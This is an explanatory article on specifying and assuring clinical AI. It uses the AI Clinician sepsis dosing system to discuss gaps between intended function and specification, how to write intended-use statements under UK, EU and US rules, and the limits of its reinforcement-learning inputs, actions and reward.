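# Specifying and assuring clinical AI when its intended use is diverse and only partly understood

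## What a clinical AI system is meant to do and what gets written down

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses data about a patient to produce something a clinician would otherwise have to work out, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a dose. Most such systems rely on machine learning. Their developers choose the data and a measure of success, then use an algorithm to find rules that score well instead of writing the rules themselves. Someone must then judge whether the resulting system is safe for patients.

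That judgement depends on what the system is supposed to do, which can mean two things. The *specification* is the explicit description from which developers build the system. It covers the system's stated use, its inputs and outputs, the objective that training maximises, and the data. The *intended function* is everything that clinicians, patients and developers want the system to do, including what nobody has written down. A system can fully meet its specification and still fail at its intended function, which in medicine can injure someone.

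### The sepsis example

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, worked through this difficulty using the AI Clinician. Researchers at Imperial College London developed the system to guide the treatment of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. It learned from the records of past intensive-care patients to recommend dose ranges of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for each four-hour window.

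People want many different things from a clinical AI system, and everyone involved, particularly developers and clinicians, understands those things only partly. The specification therefore leaves some of them out. For sepsis, the specification relies on a limited set of data points: vital signs and laboratory results. Meeting it provides little evidence about how the system will perform for patients whose condition depends on other factors. Developers who argue for the system's safety only once, before anyone uses it, will struggle to cover every clinical scenario it will encounter.

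Engineers call that kind of argument a *safety case*. It gives reasons and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It covers *hazards*, which are situations that can lead to patient harm, such as untreated low blood pressure, and *safety requirements*, which are testable conditions the system must meet to prevent a hazard or make it less likely. Habli and colleagues, citing the British charity the Health Foundation, note that writing a safety case also brings implicit assumptions into the open, where others can question them. The weak point here is that someone has to notice an assumption before writing it down.

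If the intended function were diverse but well understood, the specification would be long and expensive but possible. Partial understanding prevents developers from writing it. Clinicians treat sepsis in different ways, for example. Doctors set the overall plan while nurses make the minute-by-minute changes, and good practice has been moving away from fluids and towards vasopressors. If a developer asked several hospitals for the correct specification, they would probably give different answers.

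Habli and colleagues give two hypothetical examples of what goes missing. Some fluid loss never reaches the electronic record, so the software could recommend more fluid for a patient who a clinician can see already has too much. A clinician might also dismiss a very abnormal blood result as a probable sampling error, while the software may treat it as accurate. At the time, the system's developers had tested it only against historical records, and a 2026 review of sepsis therapy, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, still lists prospective evaluation among the steps such approaches need before deployment. Habli and colleagues conclude that assurance becomes much harder, not that it is impossible.

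### An infusion pump for contrast

Patients' lives have long depended on hospital software, but manufacturers kept its critical functions tightly defined. One example in the 2020 paper is the infusion pump, which gives a patient a drug at a set rate.

*Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* (Kim, Ayoub and colleagues, 2011) shows how precisely a device's intended behaviour can be defined. Working with researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, the team modelled the control software of a pump with a button that lets patients request an extra dose of painkiller. The model has a little over 50 states, such as "infusion paused", and about 100 transitions between them. One safety requirement was that no extra dose should be possible while the pump runs its start-up self-test. The team wrote this requirement in formal logic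 so that a program could check it against every sequence of events the model allows, whatever the user does or the hardware reports, and the model met the requirement.

Even so, only 20 of the pump's 97 safety requirements went through that process. Another 23 needed more detail than the model had, and 31 did not fit the logic but could be checked on the finished pump. The last 23 were too vague or concerned the pump's surroundings (for example, that interruptions at low flow "should be minimal"). A tight definition also does not make a device safe. According to *Toward the model-based development of a GPCA reference implementation* (Lee, 2011), the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with infusion pumps from 2005 through 2009, and firms carried out 87 recalls.

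The pump's specification is manageable mostly because the pump has a limited role. A caregiver decides how much drug the patient needs and types in the amount; the software compares it with preset limits and sounds an alarm if it falls outside them. The AI Clinician takes over some of the work that the pump leaves to people.

### The semantic gap

In *Mind the Gaps* (2019), Burton, Habli and colleagues call the difference between the intended function and the specification the *semantic gap*. They took the term from *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), in which Carl Bergenhem and colleagues worried that the definition of the driving task is partly implicit.

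They trace the gap to three causes. First, the setting is complex and keeps changing, with new bacteria, new treatments, and patients who have had different prior care. Second, the system is also complex, has technical limits (the AI Clinician has access only to the electronic record), and can behave in ways its makers did not predict. Third, software takes over decisions that used to need human judgement, so somebody has to specify that judgement, which was unnecessary while a person was exercising it.

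All of this is harder in city driving, because no driver is ready to take over and the specification has to settle what the car does in every situation, including those with no completely safe option. Manufacturers respond by confining the cars to districts they have mapped in detail. This gives up some of the intended function, but it does make the setting less complex, since the car never meets a street outside the boundary. The AI Clinician is similarly restricted to intensive-care patients and two treatments. Burton and colleagues also count its short list of inputs as a way of reducing the complexity of the setting, while warning of unintended consequences. The warning matters more than the simplification, because a patient can have fluid overload even if the software has no input for it.

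Some notation makes the gap more exact. Let W be the set of operating scenarios, where each scenario w is a combination of patient, setting, user and circumstances in which someone may use the system. For each w, let A(w) be the set of acceptable outputs. The specification covers only a subset K of W, and for each scenario w in K it permits a set of outputs B(w). The software produces an output in any scenario where someone runs it, including those outside K.

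People want the output to lie in A(w) for every w in W. Checking the system against its specification can show, at best, that the output lies in B(w) for every w in K. The gap consists of the scenarios outside K and those inside K where B(w) permits an output that is not in A(w).

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction for software written by AI agents. It describes a model gap, where the assumed environment leaves out something in the real one, and a requirement gap, where the recorded requirements differ from what people want. Narrowing one gap does not necessarily narrow the other. For example, test data from ten more hospitals will enlarge K, but if the objective rewards the wrong thing, B(w) will be wrong for the new patients too.

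The software is also limited by its inputs, because it receives only a record r(w), not w itself. Suppose two patients have identical records, r(w₁) = r(w₂), but one needs fluid and the other already has too much, so that A(w₁) and A(w₂) have no output in common. A system that always gives the same output for the same record must then be wrong about at least one of them. More training data of the same kind will not fix this. The system needs a new input, or a person needs to look at the patient.

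### From clinical purpose to learned behaviour

A clinical purpose becomes software behaviour in stages, and each stage can lose part of it.

The written record begins with the *intended-use statement*, the manufacturer's declaration of what a device is for, on whom, by whom and where it should be used. The purpose of treating sepsis is to get the patient well, but the statement also has to name the patients and the task. Naming the patients means choosing a definition of sepsis. Burton and colleagues note that earlier definitions threatened to include almost everyone in a hospital, while the current one is narrower. The AI Clinician's task covers fluids and vasopressors but not antibiotics or the rest of care. Burton and colleagues think this narrow scope is probably a benefit, but it means that the system can make a good recommendation about fluids within a treatment plan that is going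 wrong for other reasons.

Developers then turn the statement into variables and an objective. Clinicians combine the patient's history, a physical examination and the recorded numbers, but only the numbers become variables. The objective also narrows, from "treat and cure the patient" to choosing actions that will probably move the patient towards higher-scoring states, which leaves out anything without a score. One thing left out is caution about sudden changes in treatment. Clinicians tend to keep treatment steady from one hour to the next, which may well be good for patients. The AI Clinician uses only the patient's present state and could recommend an abrupt change in a vasopressor dose, even though nobody decided that such changes were acceptable. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (2026) recommends that developers of healthcare systems check at this point whether the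 stand-in labels and metrics reflect the clinical goals.

A clinical AI system learns the habits of the hospitals that produced its training data. The data record what treatment patients received and what happened to them, but much less often why a clinician chose that treatment. A decision based on how the patient looked appears in the training set as if it were based on the recorded numbers.

The last stage is training. A learning algorithm can pick up a skill that nobody knows how to specify, but Burton and colleagues explain that developers then have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intent, instead of writing down the intended behaviour. They give the example of an image classifier that rated an object 83% likely to be a pedestrian. One frame later, with no difference a person could see, it rated the object 26% likely to be a pedestrian and 67% likely to be a road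 sign.

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty using a standard rule of requirements engineering, D, S ⊨ R. Given the assumptions D about the environment, a machine that behaves as specified in S should satisfy the requirements R, which are the properties that people want to hold. For a learned system, S is incomplete because the behaviour comes from data, and D includes assumptions about the data that may be unstated. The rule can hold under ordinary conditions and fail under others that are just as legitimate. The paper treats each such failure as evidence that the assumptions, the requirements or the specification needs revising. This is sensible, though in a hospital it is better to find the failures in simulation.

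### What a system outputs and what the output is for

A system can go through all those stages with excellent test results and still be the wrong tool. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) explains this with a distinction from the philosophy of technology. The *effect function* of an artefact is the effect people want from its behaviour, such as an electric screwdriver tightening screws. The *purpose function* is the state of affairs to which that effect should contribute, such as a painting hanging on the wall. For medical AI, the effect function is usually a prediction or a classification, and the purpose function might be diagnosis or triage.

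What a clinical AI system is meant to do and what gets written down can differ in several ways. Sometimes the purpose is unsound, as with software that classifies photographs of faces to detect criminality, which no established theory of crime supports. Sometimes the outputs conflict with existing knowledge. One system appeared to identify cancers from traces of microbes with 95% to 100% accuracy, but many of the microbes it picked out had no known link to human disease, and some came from environments where no humans live. A later study invalidated the result.

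Sometimes an output is accurate but unsuitable for its purpose. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a system that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as having a low risk of death. This matched the recorded outcomes because hospitals treated those patients aggressively in intensive care. Triage, however, requires knowing the risk a patient would face without that treatment. A hospital that gave asthmatic patients lower priority because of the ranking would withhold the care that had kept their death rate down. In the notation above, "low risk" was in B(w), because it matched the recorded outcomes, but not in A(w).

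Ratti and Zuchowski disagree with Caruana's remedy, which is to use a simpler and more explainable model. They would have developers document what the data reflect, in this case the risk of death under current treatment, and compare that with the system's purpose. This takes little effort and is worth doing for any system, but it works only if somebody thinks to ask how hospitals were treating asthmatic patients, and people tend not to record such facts until they matter. An explainable model at least gives a reader a chance to notice the odd pattern, so the two remedies seem complementary.

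### Are not all requirements incomplete?

Much of this may be familiar to software engineers. Krentsel and colleagues trace the problem back through decades of software engineering, and to the economics of contracts, which cannot list every contingency. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety requirements as scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and unstated human expectations. Even the pump had 23 requirements that were vague or about its surroundings. Every safety case is written from incomplete requirements, so incompleteness alone does not rule one out.

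Burton and colleagues grant that the problem is general, and say engineers already deal with it by reviewing requirements systematically and running field tests on representative samples. But they argue that doing so becomes much harder when the environment is unpredictable and decisions are moving from people to the system.

The comparison with the pump suggests more than a difference of degree, because it matters who deals with the cases that nobody foresaw. The pump's specification does not need to cover what dose of painkiller an unusual patient should get, because a clinician sets it. When an unusual patient has sepsis, the AI Clinician produces a recommendation as it would for anyone else. A clinician still makes the final decision, but this protects the patient only as far as that clinician has the time and the grounds to disagree. Engineers also have more trouble predicting what a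 learned system will do. They can read the pump's rules to find out how it would respond to an event they had overlooked, but they generally have to run a learned system to find out.

Nobody writes a complete specification for a junior doctor either, but people fill in what their instructions leave out. Krentsel and colleagues argue that human programmers would reject a data store that stores nothing, even if no requirement forbade it, but that one cannot assume the same of an AI agent. Asking doctors to spell out what they do would recover only part of the missing specification, because people often find it easier to judge a concrete case than to state the rule behind it. Burton and colleagues also suspect that some of what clinicians report about their own reasoning is rationalisation after the fact.

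Complete requirements exist for some things. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where one formula fixes the right answer for all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. Even then, the formula doesn't cover the circuit's timing or its tolerance of heat. The pump is harder to specify completely than the adder, and the sepsis system is much harder still. The sepsis system's developers have some control over this difficulty, because they choose how much of the clinical decision to hand over to the system.

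## Writing the intended-use statement

Developers use the intended-use statement to record how much of a clinical decision they are handing to software. It is often only a paragraph long, but much of medical device law depends on it, and one careless phrase can change what the manufacturer has to prove.

### What the statement decides in law

British law uses the term "intended purpose", which *The Medical Devices Regulations 2002* defines as the use that a manufacturer gives for a device on the labelling, in the instructions or in promotional materials. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease, so the same code could be a medical device when one company sells it but not when another does.

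In *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) judges intended purpose by what an objective observer would take it to be after reading the manufacturer's public materials and technical documents, so the manufacturer's private intentions do not settle it.

The EU's Regulation 2017/745 defines intended purpose in nearly the same way, but also includes sales statements and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation. According to *Intended purpose*, a guide to the regulation, manufacturers should define the purpose first, because it determines whether the regulation applies and which of four risk classes the device is in. British law also has four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest), and higher classes have stricter evidence requirements.

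A manufacturer's evidence has to cover every kind of patient included in the intended-use statement. If the statement does not fully specify the patients, the MHRA assumes the largest possible population, so leaving out a detail broadens the claim.

In the US, too, software counts as a device because of its intended use. Federal regulations (21 CFR 801.4) define intended use as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from the company's claims, the product's design or the way the company distributes it.

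Since 2016, however, US law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains how it interprets the exclusion. The guidance is not binding. To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
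- It works from medical information of the kind clinicians ordinarily discuss, such as a single laboratory result or a practice guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Small changes in the intended use can change whether a product counts as a device. The FDA's examples of software that can qualify as non-device include a program that uses a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry to suggest several options for intravenous fluids. At the FDA's public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), staff classed software that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm as a device. The alarm is a specific diagnostic output, and it supports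 a decision too urgent for independent review. Staff also treated hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings from a patient's record as a pattern.

A sepsis dosing adviser like the AI Clinician would almost certainly be a device under these criteria. It recommends a dose range for a critically ill patient, and the clinician has little time to check the reasoning. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules when software gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate. That policy would not cover the adviser, because the software would still have to meet the other conditions and because clinicians often disagree about how much fluid or vasopressor to give.

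FDA staff said that a risk score for intensive-care patients could still be excluded from device rules if nobody needs it for an urgent decision. This makes sense because the exclusion depends on a clinician being able to check the software's work, but this reasoning assumes that a clinician who has time to check will do so.

### The elements of a statement

A good intended-use statement covers the medical function, patients, users, setting, inputs, effect on care and exclusions. The MHRA illustrates most of these with an imaginary product that examines eye scans for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes). The manufacturer's first attempt describes software that monitors disease progression in "patients with diabetes" and alerts users when to refer them for treatment.

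That version states the medical function too broadly. "Monitoring disease progression" could cover any stage of the disease, while the product may suit only the early stages. The improved statement limits the function to helping identify stage 1 retinopathy.

The patient group is also too broad. The developers trained the software only on people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes and had not shown that it worked for anyone else. The better statement therefore limits use to people in that age range with confirmed type 2 diabetes.

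The manufacturer has to specify users' roles and any qualifications or training they need. A community optometrist who refers patients to a specialist does a different job from a hospital consultant who chooses treatment, so evidence from one use doesn't automatically apply to the other, even within the same patient pathway. The setting includes the equipment and computer systems around the software as well as the building, so the improved statement also lists compatible scanners and operating systems.

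The statement should specify inputs just as precisely. The FDA recommends that labelling for software seeking the exclusion state what information is required, how users should obtain it and how good the data must be. The output should also alert the clinician to missing or corrupted values. These are good practices for any clinical system, including those that are plainly devices.

The statement should then explain how the output is meant to influence care. The MHRA considers a purpose vague if the manufacturer leaves this out. A score that prompts a doctor to examine someone sooner needs different evidence from a score that determines who gets a drug.

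Exclusions come last and are easy to neglect. If manufacturers do not list the patients, users and settings for which the device is unsuitable, the MHRA assumes the widest application. Manufacturers must also document reasonably foreseeable misuse.

A precise statement can still claim more than the evidence supports. In another of the MHRA's invented cases, a manufacturer sells software to help general practitioners find gall bladder cancer in adults aged 18 to 70. Its ultrasound images came from a single centre of excellence, where specialist radiographers used one type of scanner. More than 80% of the patients were women, and all were between 43 and 79. The manufacturer has to test the software with general practitioners and restrict it to patients aged 45 to 75, and reaches the market two years late. As a general rule, the MHRA says that every claim in the statement should be testable.

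### A statement for a sepsis dosing adviser

A statement for software like the AI Clinician might read as follows:

> The software recommends dose ranges of intravenous fluid and vasopressor for the next four hours. It is for adults in intensive care who meet the 2016 international definition of sepsis. Intensive-care doctors trained in its use consult it when they review a patient's treatment. It reads vital signs, laboratory results and recorded treatments from the electronic health record, and gives no recommendation if a vital sign is over one hour old or a laboratory result over 12 hours old. The doctor examines the patient, compares the recommendation with their own plan and decides the doses. The software does not diagnose sepsis, choose antibiotics or control a pump. It is not for use in patients who are pregnant, on dialysis or receiving end-of-life care.

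This covers every element, and a manufacturer could collect evidence for it. It still leaves many situations open:

- A patient has both sepsis and a severe brain injury. Doctors treating septic shock commonly aim for a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) of about 65 mmHg, but after a brain injury they often aim higher to keep blood flowing to the brain. The statement includes this patient and gives no target.
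- A patient received two litres of fluid in an ambulance, and nobody entered it in the hospital's record.
- A patient is also bleeding and needs blood more than either of the treatments on offer.
- A patient's heart is failing and cannot cope with an amount of fluid that would help most people.
- A laboratory result is 11 hours old, and the patient has deteriorated since.
- A nurse adjusts the vasopressor between the doctor's reviews, using a range that the software produced three hours ago. The statement does not list nurses as users.
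- A patient with sepsis is waiting in the emergency department because intensive care is full. The statement excludes this setting, but the staff there need help with the same decision.

The manufacturer could, for example, exclude patients with the brain injury, which removes those scenarios from K in the notation of the previous section. But the software will keep producing doses for them unless it can recognise the injury from the record or someone remembers the exclusion.

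Alternatively, the doctor could enter a target pressure for each patient. Two patients who need different pressures would then have different records, and the one with the brain injury could still benefit. But the manufacturer would need evidence that the recommendations are sound at higher targets, and past records may not show what pressure the doctors were aiming for.

The simplest option is to add a sentence telling doctors to allow for unusual blood pressure targets. The software stays the same, but doctors must then adjust the dose range themselves, which is awkward because they can't infer the right range for one target from a range designed for another. For a first version, the best of these options is probably to exclude patients with unusual targets, using an automatic check of the record and a question to the doctor.

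### How broad should the use be?

A narrow intended use is easier to specify and to assure. If a team tests a system on 300 patients of one kind and finds no serious errors, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors for such patients is below about 1%. If the statement covers ten kinds of patient, and the team can't assume that results for one kind apply to another, it needs 300 of each, or 3,000 in total, for the same assurance about each kind. Each kind also brings its own exceptions, which someone has to anticipate.

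A narrow intended use also has disadvantages. Patients with several illnesses are often the hardest to treat, so a clinician might most want help with them, but they are among the first people a cautious manufacturer will exclude. They still get their usual care, which may be good, but they miss whatever the software could have added. If a hospital needs a separate product for each small group, it may not buy any.

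Where there is doubt, the MHRA advises manufacturers to start with a specific purpose and add to it as evidence becomes available. It also warns against combining unrelated functions, such as separate modules for predicting sepsis and cardiac arrest in a patient-triage product. The manufacturer needs evidence for every module, and there may be no sensible overall purpose to test in a trial.

The case for starting with a narrow intended use is strong for sepsis dosing, because a wrong dose can kill and doctors can still treat the excluded patients. It is weaker for low-risk software, or where patients would otherwise get no care. Any boundary the manufacturer sets improves safety only if people keep to it, and the emergency department in the example has strong reasons to use the software outside it.

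### When the goal changes to fit the tool

Narrowing can also go wrong when developers change what a tool does without changing how they describe it. Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, studied ten articles, published between January 2023 and June 2024, on decision-support tools that use the free text in health records. In three of the ten, the target variable, which is what the developers trained the model to predict, did not match the tool's clinical goal.

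One team wanted to direct people with lower back pain to the best treatment. Its data showed which treatments clinicians had referred patients to but not whether those treatments had worked, so the model learned to predict referrals. Another team wanted to detect depression in cancer patients because clinicians were missing it, but its training data labelled the patients whose depression had been missed as not depressed. The third team wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by a hospital's priority rules, but trained its model on past decisions that had not always followed those rules.

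All three teams knew about the problem and discussed it in their articles. They carried on because their data could still serve other goals. The depression and referral projects could pursue efficiency through automation, though they couldn't improve quality as hoped. The back-pain team could measure whether adding text from the records improved prediction. Each project could also produce a publishable result.

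Kernahan and colleagues object that the original clinical problem remained. They accept that designers often revise a goal after learning that they had misunderstood the problem, but none of these teams concluded that the problem was unreal or unimportant. The teams also did not discuss whether the efficiency was worth having without the quality. If clinicians have to recheck every referral because the categories are unreliable, automation may save little time.

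The MHRA also tells manufacturers to narrow a purpose to what their data support. But the MHRA's eye-scan manufacturer has to state the narrower claim openly, whereas the back-pain article's abstract still referred to "suggesting optimal treatments". The summaries of the other two tools were accurate but left out the limitation that mattered, so a hospital manager who read only those summaries could easily have bought the wrong tool.

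Kernahan and colleagues found mismatches in three of ten cases, but they say they cannot infer from this how common the problem is in medical AI. They studied published research projects, not products on sale, and had no access to the full datasets, so they could have missed mismatches in the other seven. Their practical advice is that teams should build datasets for the clinical goal and decide before they start what result would make them stop.

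### Does the wording or the function count?

The MHRA asked regulators, clinicians, companies, patient representatives and others about intended purpose at a workshop on 5 February 2026. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the delegates' views, which are not agency policy. The delegates discussed only products built on large language models, which generate text and can attempt many kinds of task.

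The delegates identified words that tended to signal a medical purpose, including verbs such as "diagnose", "assess", "screen", "prescribe" and "reduce", and nouns such as "disease", "disorder" and "abnormality". Outputs about changes to dosage or treatment, or about the risk of a condition, also suggested a medical purpose. But the delegates agreed that no single word determines whether a purpose is medical. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but they thought it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication.

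They also thought that a model telling someone "You have this disease" suggested a medical device, while one saying "You may have this disease" did not. This distinction is shaky. A frightened user may not notice the word "may", and under the definition in the same MHRA document, software for lay users may count as allowing direct diagnosis even if it gives only an indicative diagnosis.

Delegates had little faith in disclaimers such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice". A language model does not always behave as its manufacturer intends, and a disclaimer does not stop it from giving a diagnosis. Delegates thought that a product's actual function and risks should decide whether it is a medical device. They wanted manufacturers to build in technical limits, such as restricting answers to approved uses or disabling diagnostic outputs in non-clinical tools. But they noted that users who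 find a regulated product too restrictive may turn to a general-purpose model without such limits.

When considering two real products, the delegates relied more on what the software did with patient data than on vocabulary. For TORTUS, which turns recorded consultations into clinical notes, they noted that closer integration with health records could make errors more serious. For Nu, a health coach from the digital healthcare company Numan, they gave most weight to its use of personal medical data.

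Numan positions Nu as a wellness tool, not a medical device, and planned to add explanations of users' own blood test results. Suppose Nu can give general advice about diet, store what a user has told it, display a blood result and explain what the test measures. Each feature seems low-risk. A user who has complained of tiredness then asks about her latest result. Nu replies that her iron is low, that low iron often causes tiredness, and that she should eat more iron-rich food.

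She now has an explanation for her symptom and a treatment for it. She may decide not to see a doctor, who would have asked why her iron was low and might have found internal bleeding. A manufacturer could have approved all four features by comparing each one separately with the original wellness statement, so it needs to test them together, in whole conversations with realistic users.

The law is unclear about when Nu would become a medical device. Delegates said current rules do not settle whether telling someone she has low iron, rather than that she is anaemic, counts as direct diagnosis. They suggested that makers of products near the boundary publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product isn't a device and how they keep its functions from expanding. The MHRA would not enforce it. While Nu remains outside the definition of a device, Numan has no duty under the device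 regulations to monitor what happens to its users.

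## Turning a clinical purpose into inputs, actions and a reward

To turn a written description of a sepsis dosing adviser into a model they can train, developers have to choose the numbers that will represent a patient, the doses the software can recommend, how often it recommends them, and what counts as a good result. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes these choices for the AI Clinician in enough detail for others to see what each one leaves out.

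The team used *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system to choose actions that maximise a total numerical reward over time. The result is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each recorded patient state. Doctors also have a policy in this sense, which researchers can estimate from what the doctors did. Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error, but letting software experiment on patients with sepsis would be unethical, so the AI Clinician learned only from records of past treatment.

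### The AI Clinician's decision process

The AI Clinician treats sepsis care as a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of a series of decisions. At each step the patient is in some state, someone takes an action, and the patient moves to a new state with a certain probability. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, regardless of how the patient reached that state.

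To define the states, the team collected 48 variables for each patient, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, and the fluids and vasopressors already given. They averaged or summed these values over four-hour blocks, for up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar values, and each group became a state. Two more states represent death and discharge.

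There are 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The lowest level of each is none, and the other four are quartiles of the doses that doctors had given. For fluid, the quartiles over four hours are up to 50 ml, 50 to 180 ml, 180 to 530 ml, and more than 530 ml.

The team estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often patients in one state moved to each of the other states after a given action. They ignored any transition that occurred fewer than five times, so that the software could recommend only treatments that doctors had used reasonably often.

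The reward is +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. It arrives at the end of the patient's record, and nothing before that earns or loses any points. The value of taking action a in state s is then

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ V(s′)]

where the sum runs over every possible next state s′. T is the probability of moving to s′, R is any reward on arrival, and V is the expected value of following the policy from there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The team set it at 0.99, so that a reward 18 steps away, which is the full 72 hours, still counts for about 83% of its size. They wanted late deaths to matter nearly as much as early ones.

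Training starts with a random policy. The algorithm calculates the value of each state under that policy, updates the policy to choose the action with the highest Q-value in each state, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

The team trained the AI Clinician on four-fifths of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital, and later tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals. On average it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients at the 128 hospitals had been on vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have been on them 30% of the time under the AI Clinician's policy.

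### What the inputs leave out

Fluid balance is one of the 48 variables, but unrecorded losses or fluid given in an ambulance will make it wrong. A doctor might catch the error by listening to the patient's lungs or looking for swollen legs, but the model has no variable for either.

The model's state includes some of the patient's history, as a set of existing illnesses, but mostly omits the order of recent events because of the Markov assumption. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected that such a model cannot capture the trends that doctors use to judge what a patient needs. Someone whose blood pressure has been falling for 12 hours could be assigned the same state as someone who is recovering.

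The model also cannot represent a doctor's doubt about an odd blood result. The developers corrected obvious errors and capped values at clinically plausible limits, but the software uses a wrong result within those limits like any other, until a new value arrives or a time limit runs out.

The clustering loses more information, because the algorithm groups patients by how similar their data are overall, regardless of whether they respond to fluid in the same way. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including three of the AI Clinician's developers, sorted similar sepsis data into 100 groups and trained a policy. They then repeated the process four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups,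 agreement with the original policy fell to 14%. Random guessing among 25 actions would give 4%, so the policies had something in common, but a patient's recommended dose depended largely on a technical setting with no clinical meaning.

### What the actions and time steps leave out

The developers counted salt solutions, other fluids and blood products together as "fluid", after adjusting for their concentration. A bag of blood and a bag of salt water can therefore be the same action, so the model cannot represent what the bleeding patient in the previous section needs. The top level of fluid also has no upper limit, so one litre and three litres are the same action.

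Leaving treatments out of a system's list of actions can distort its recommendations about those that remain. Gottesman and colleagues trained a system that could decide only when to intubate a patient (insert a breathing tube). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care and intubation was the only treatment available to it. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors as options. Because the AI Clinician's scope is also narrow, it might recommend more vasopressor for a patient who needs a surgeon to drain an abscess.

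The four-hour steps hide the order of events. Vasopressors work almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can drop sharply, a doctor can start the drug, and the pressure can recover, all within one step. As Jeter and colleagues point out, the summary of that step may then show a normal average pressure and a vasopressor, from which the software could learn that patients with normal blood pressure should have vasopressors. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the developers conceded that four hours is "quite coarse" and called it an initial compromise between the data available and the ability to model sudden changes.

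Doctors' reasons for keeping a dose steady are also absent. Burton and colleagues had noticed that the system could recommend abrupt changes in vasopressor dose, and the reward shows why: a policy that swings between high and low doses loses no points unless the swings show up as deaths. (Researchers later retrained the system with safety in mind, which the next section describes.)

### What the reward leaves out

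Jeter and colleagues thought the AI Clinician had been trained on the wrong reward. Fluids and vasopressors act on blood pressure over minutes and hours, and a system that gets no reward for maintaining blood pressure may never learn to use them for that purpose. In their re-creation of the AI Clinician, they found a patient whose blood pressure was below the recommended 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period while the software recommended no treatment.

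Komorowski and colleagues answered that a single patient proves little, and that the re-creation was a different model, which used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They also defended the reward. Survival is what matters to patients, and in several trials, treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels had led to worse survival. They wrote that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good".

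The developers have the stronger argument about the goal. A reward for reaching 65 mmHg would build a disputed target into the system, and the patient with a brain injury in the previous section shows how that could go wrong. But a reward that comes so late is hard to learn from. Each patient provides only one outcome, survival or death, for judging up to 18 dosing decisions, and that outcome also depends on everything that happened in the following weeks. They accept that their first model may have learned some incorrect decisions.

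Patients also want more than survival, but the reward is +100 both for someone who goes home well and for someone who needs dialysis for life. Some patients, or their families, decide against further intensive treatment. Staff then stop the vasopressors to let the patient die in comfort, which in the data looks like a dosing decision followed by a death. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes this problem and notes that the records in question don't label the goals of care. It cites studies in which the share of intensive-care deaths that followed a withdrawal of treatment ranged from 0% to 84%.

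The AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been deliberately limited. They removed anyone who had received vasopressors, was no longer on them at the end of the data period, and died within 24 hours of it. The rule is sensible, but it is a guess, because nobody recorded the conversations about limiting treatment in usable form. It misses patients who died two days later and those whose families decided against starting the drugs.

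### When different patients share a state

Suppose two kinds of patient fall into the same recorded state. For 90% of them, extra fluid raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points. The other 10% have hearts that cannot cope with it, and for them it lowers the chance by 10 points. The average effect is

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 points

which is positive, so a policy that maximises average survival recommends fluid for everyone in that state. Among 1,000 such patients, 18 more of the first kind survive and 10 more of the second kind die. The policy is correct by its own objective, and it harms one patient in ten.

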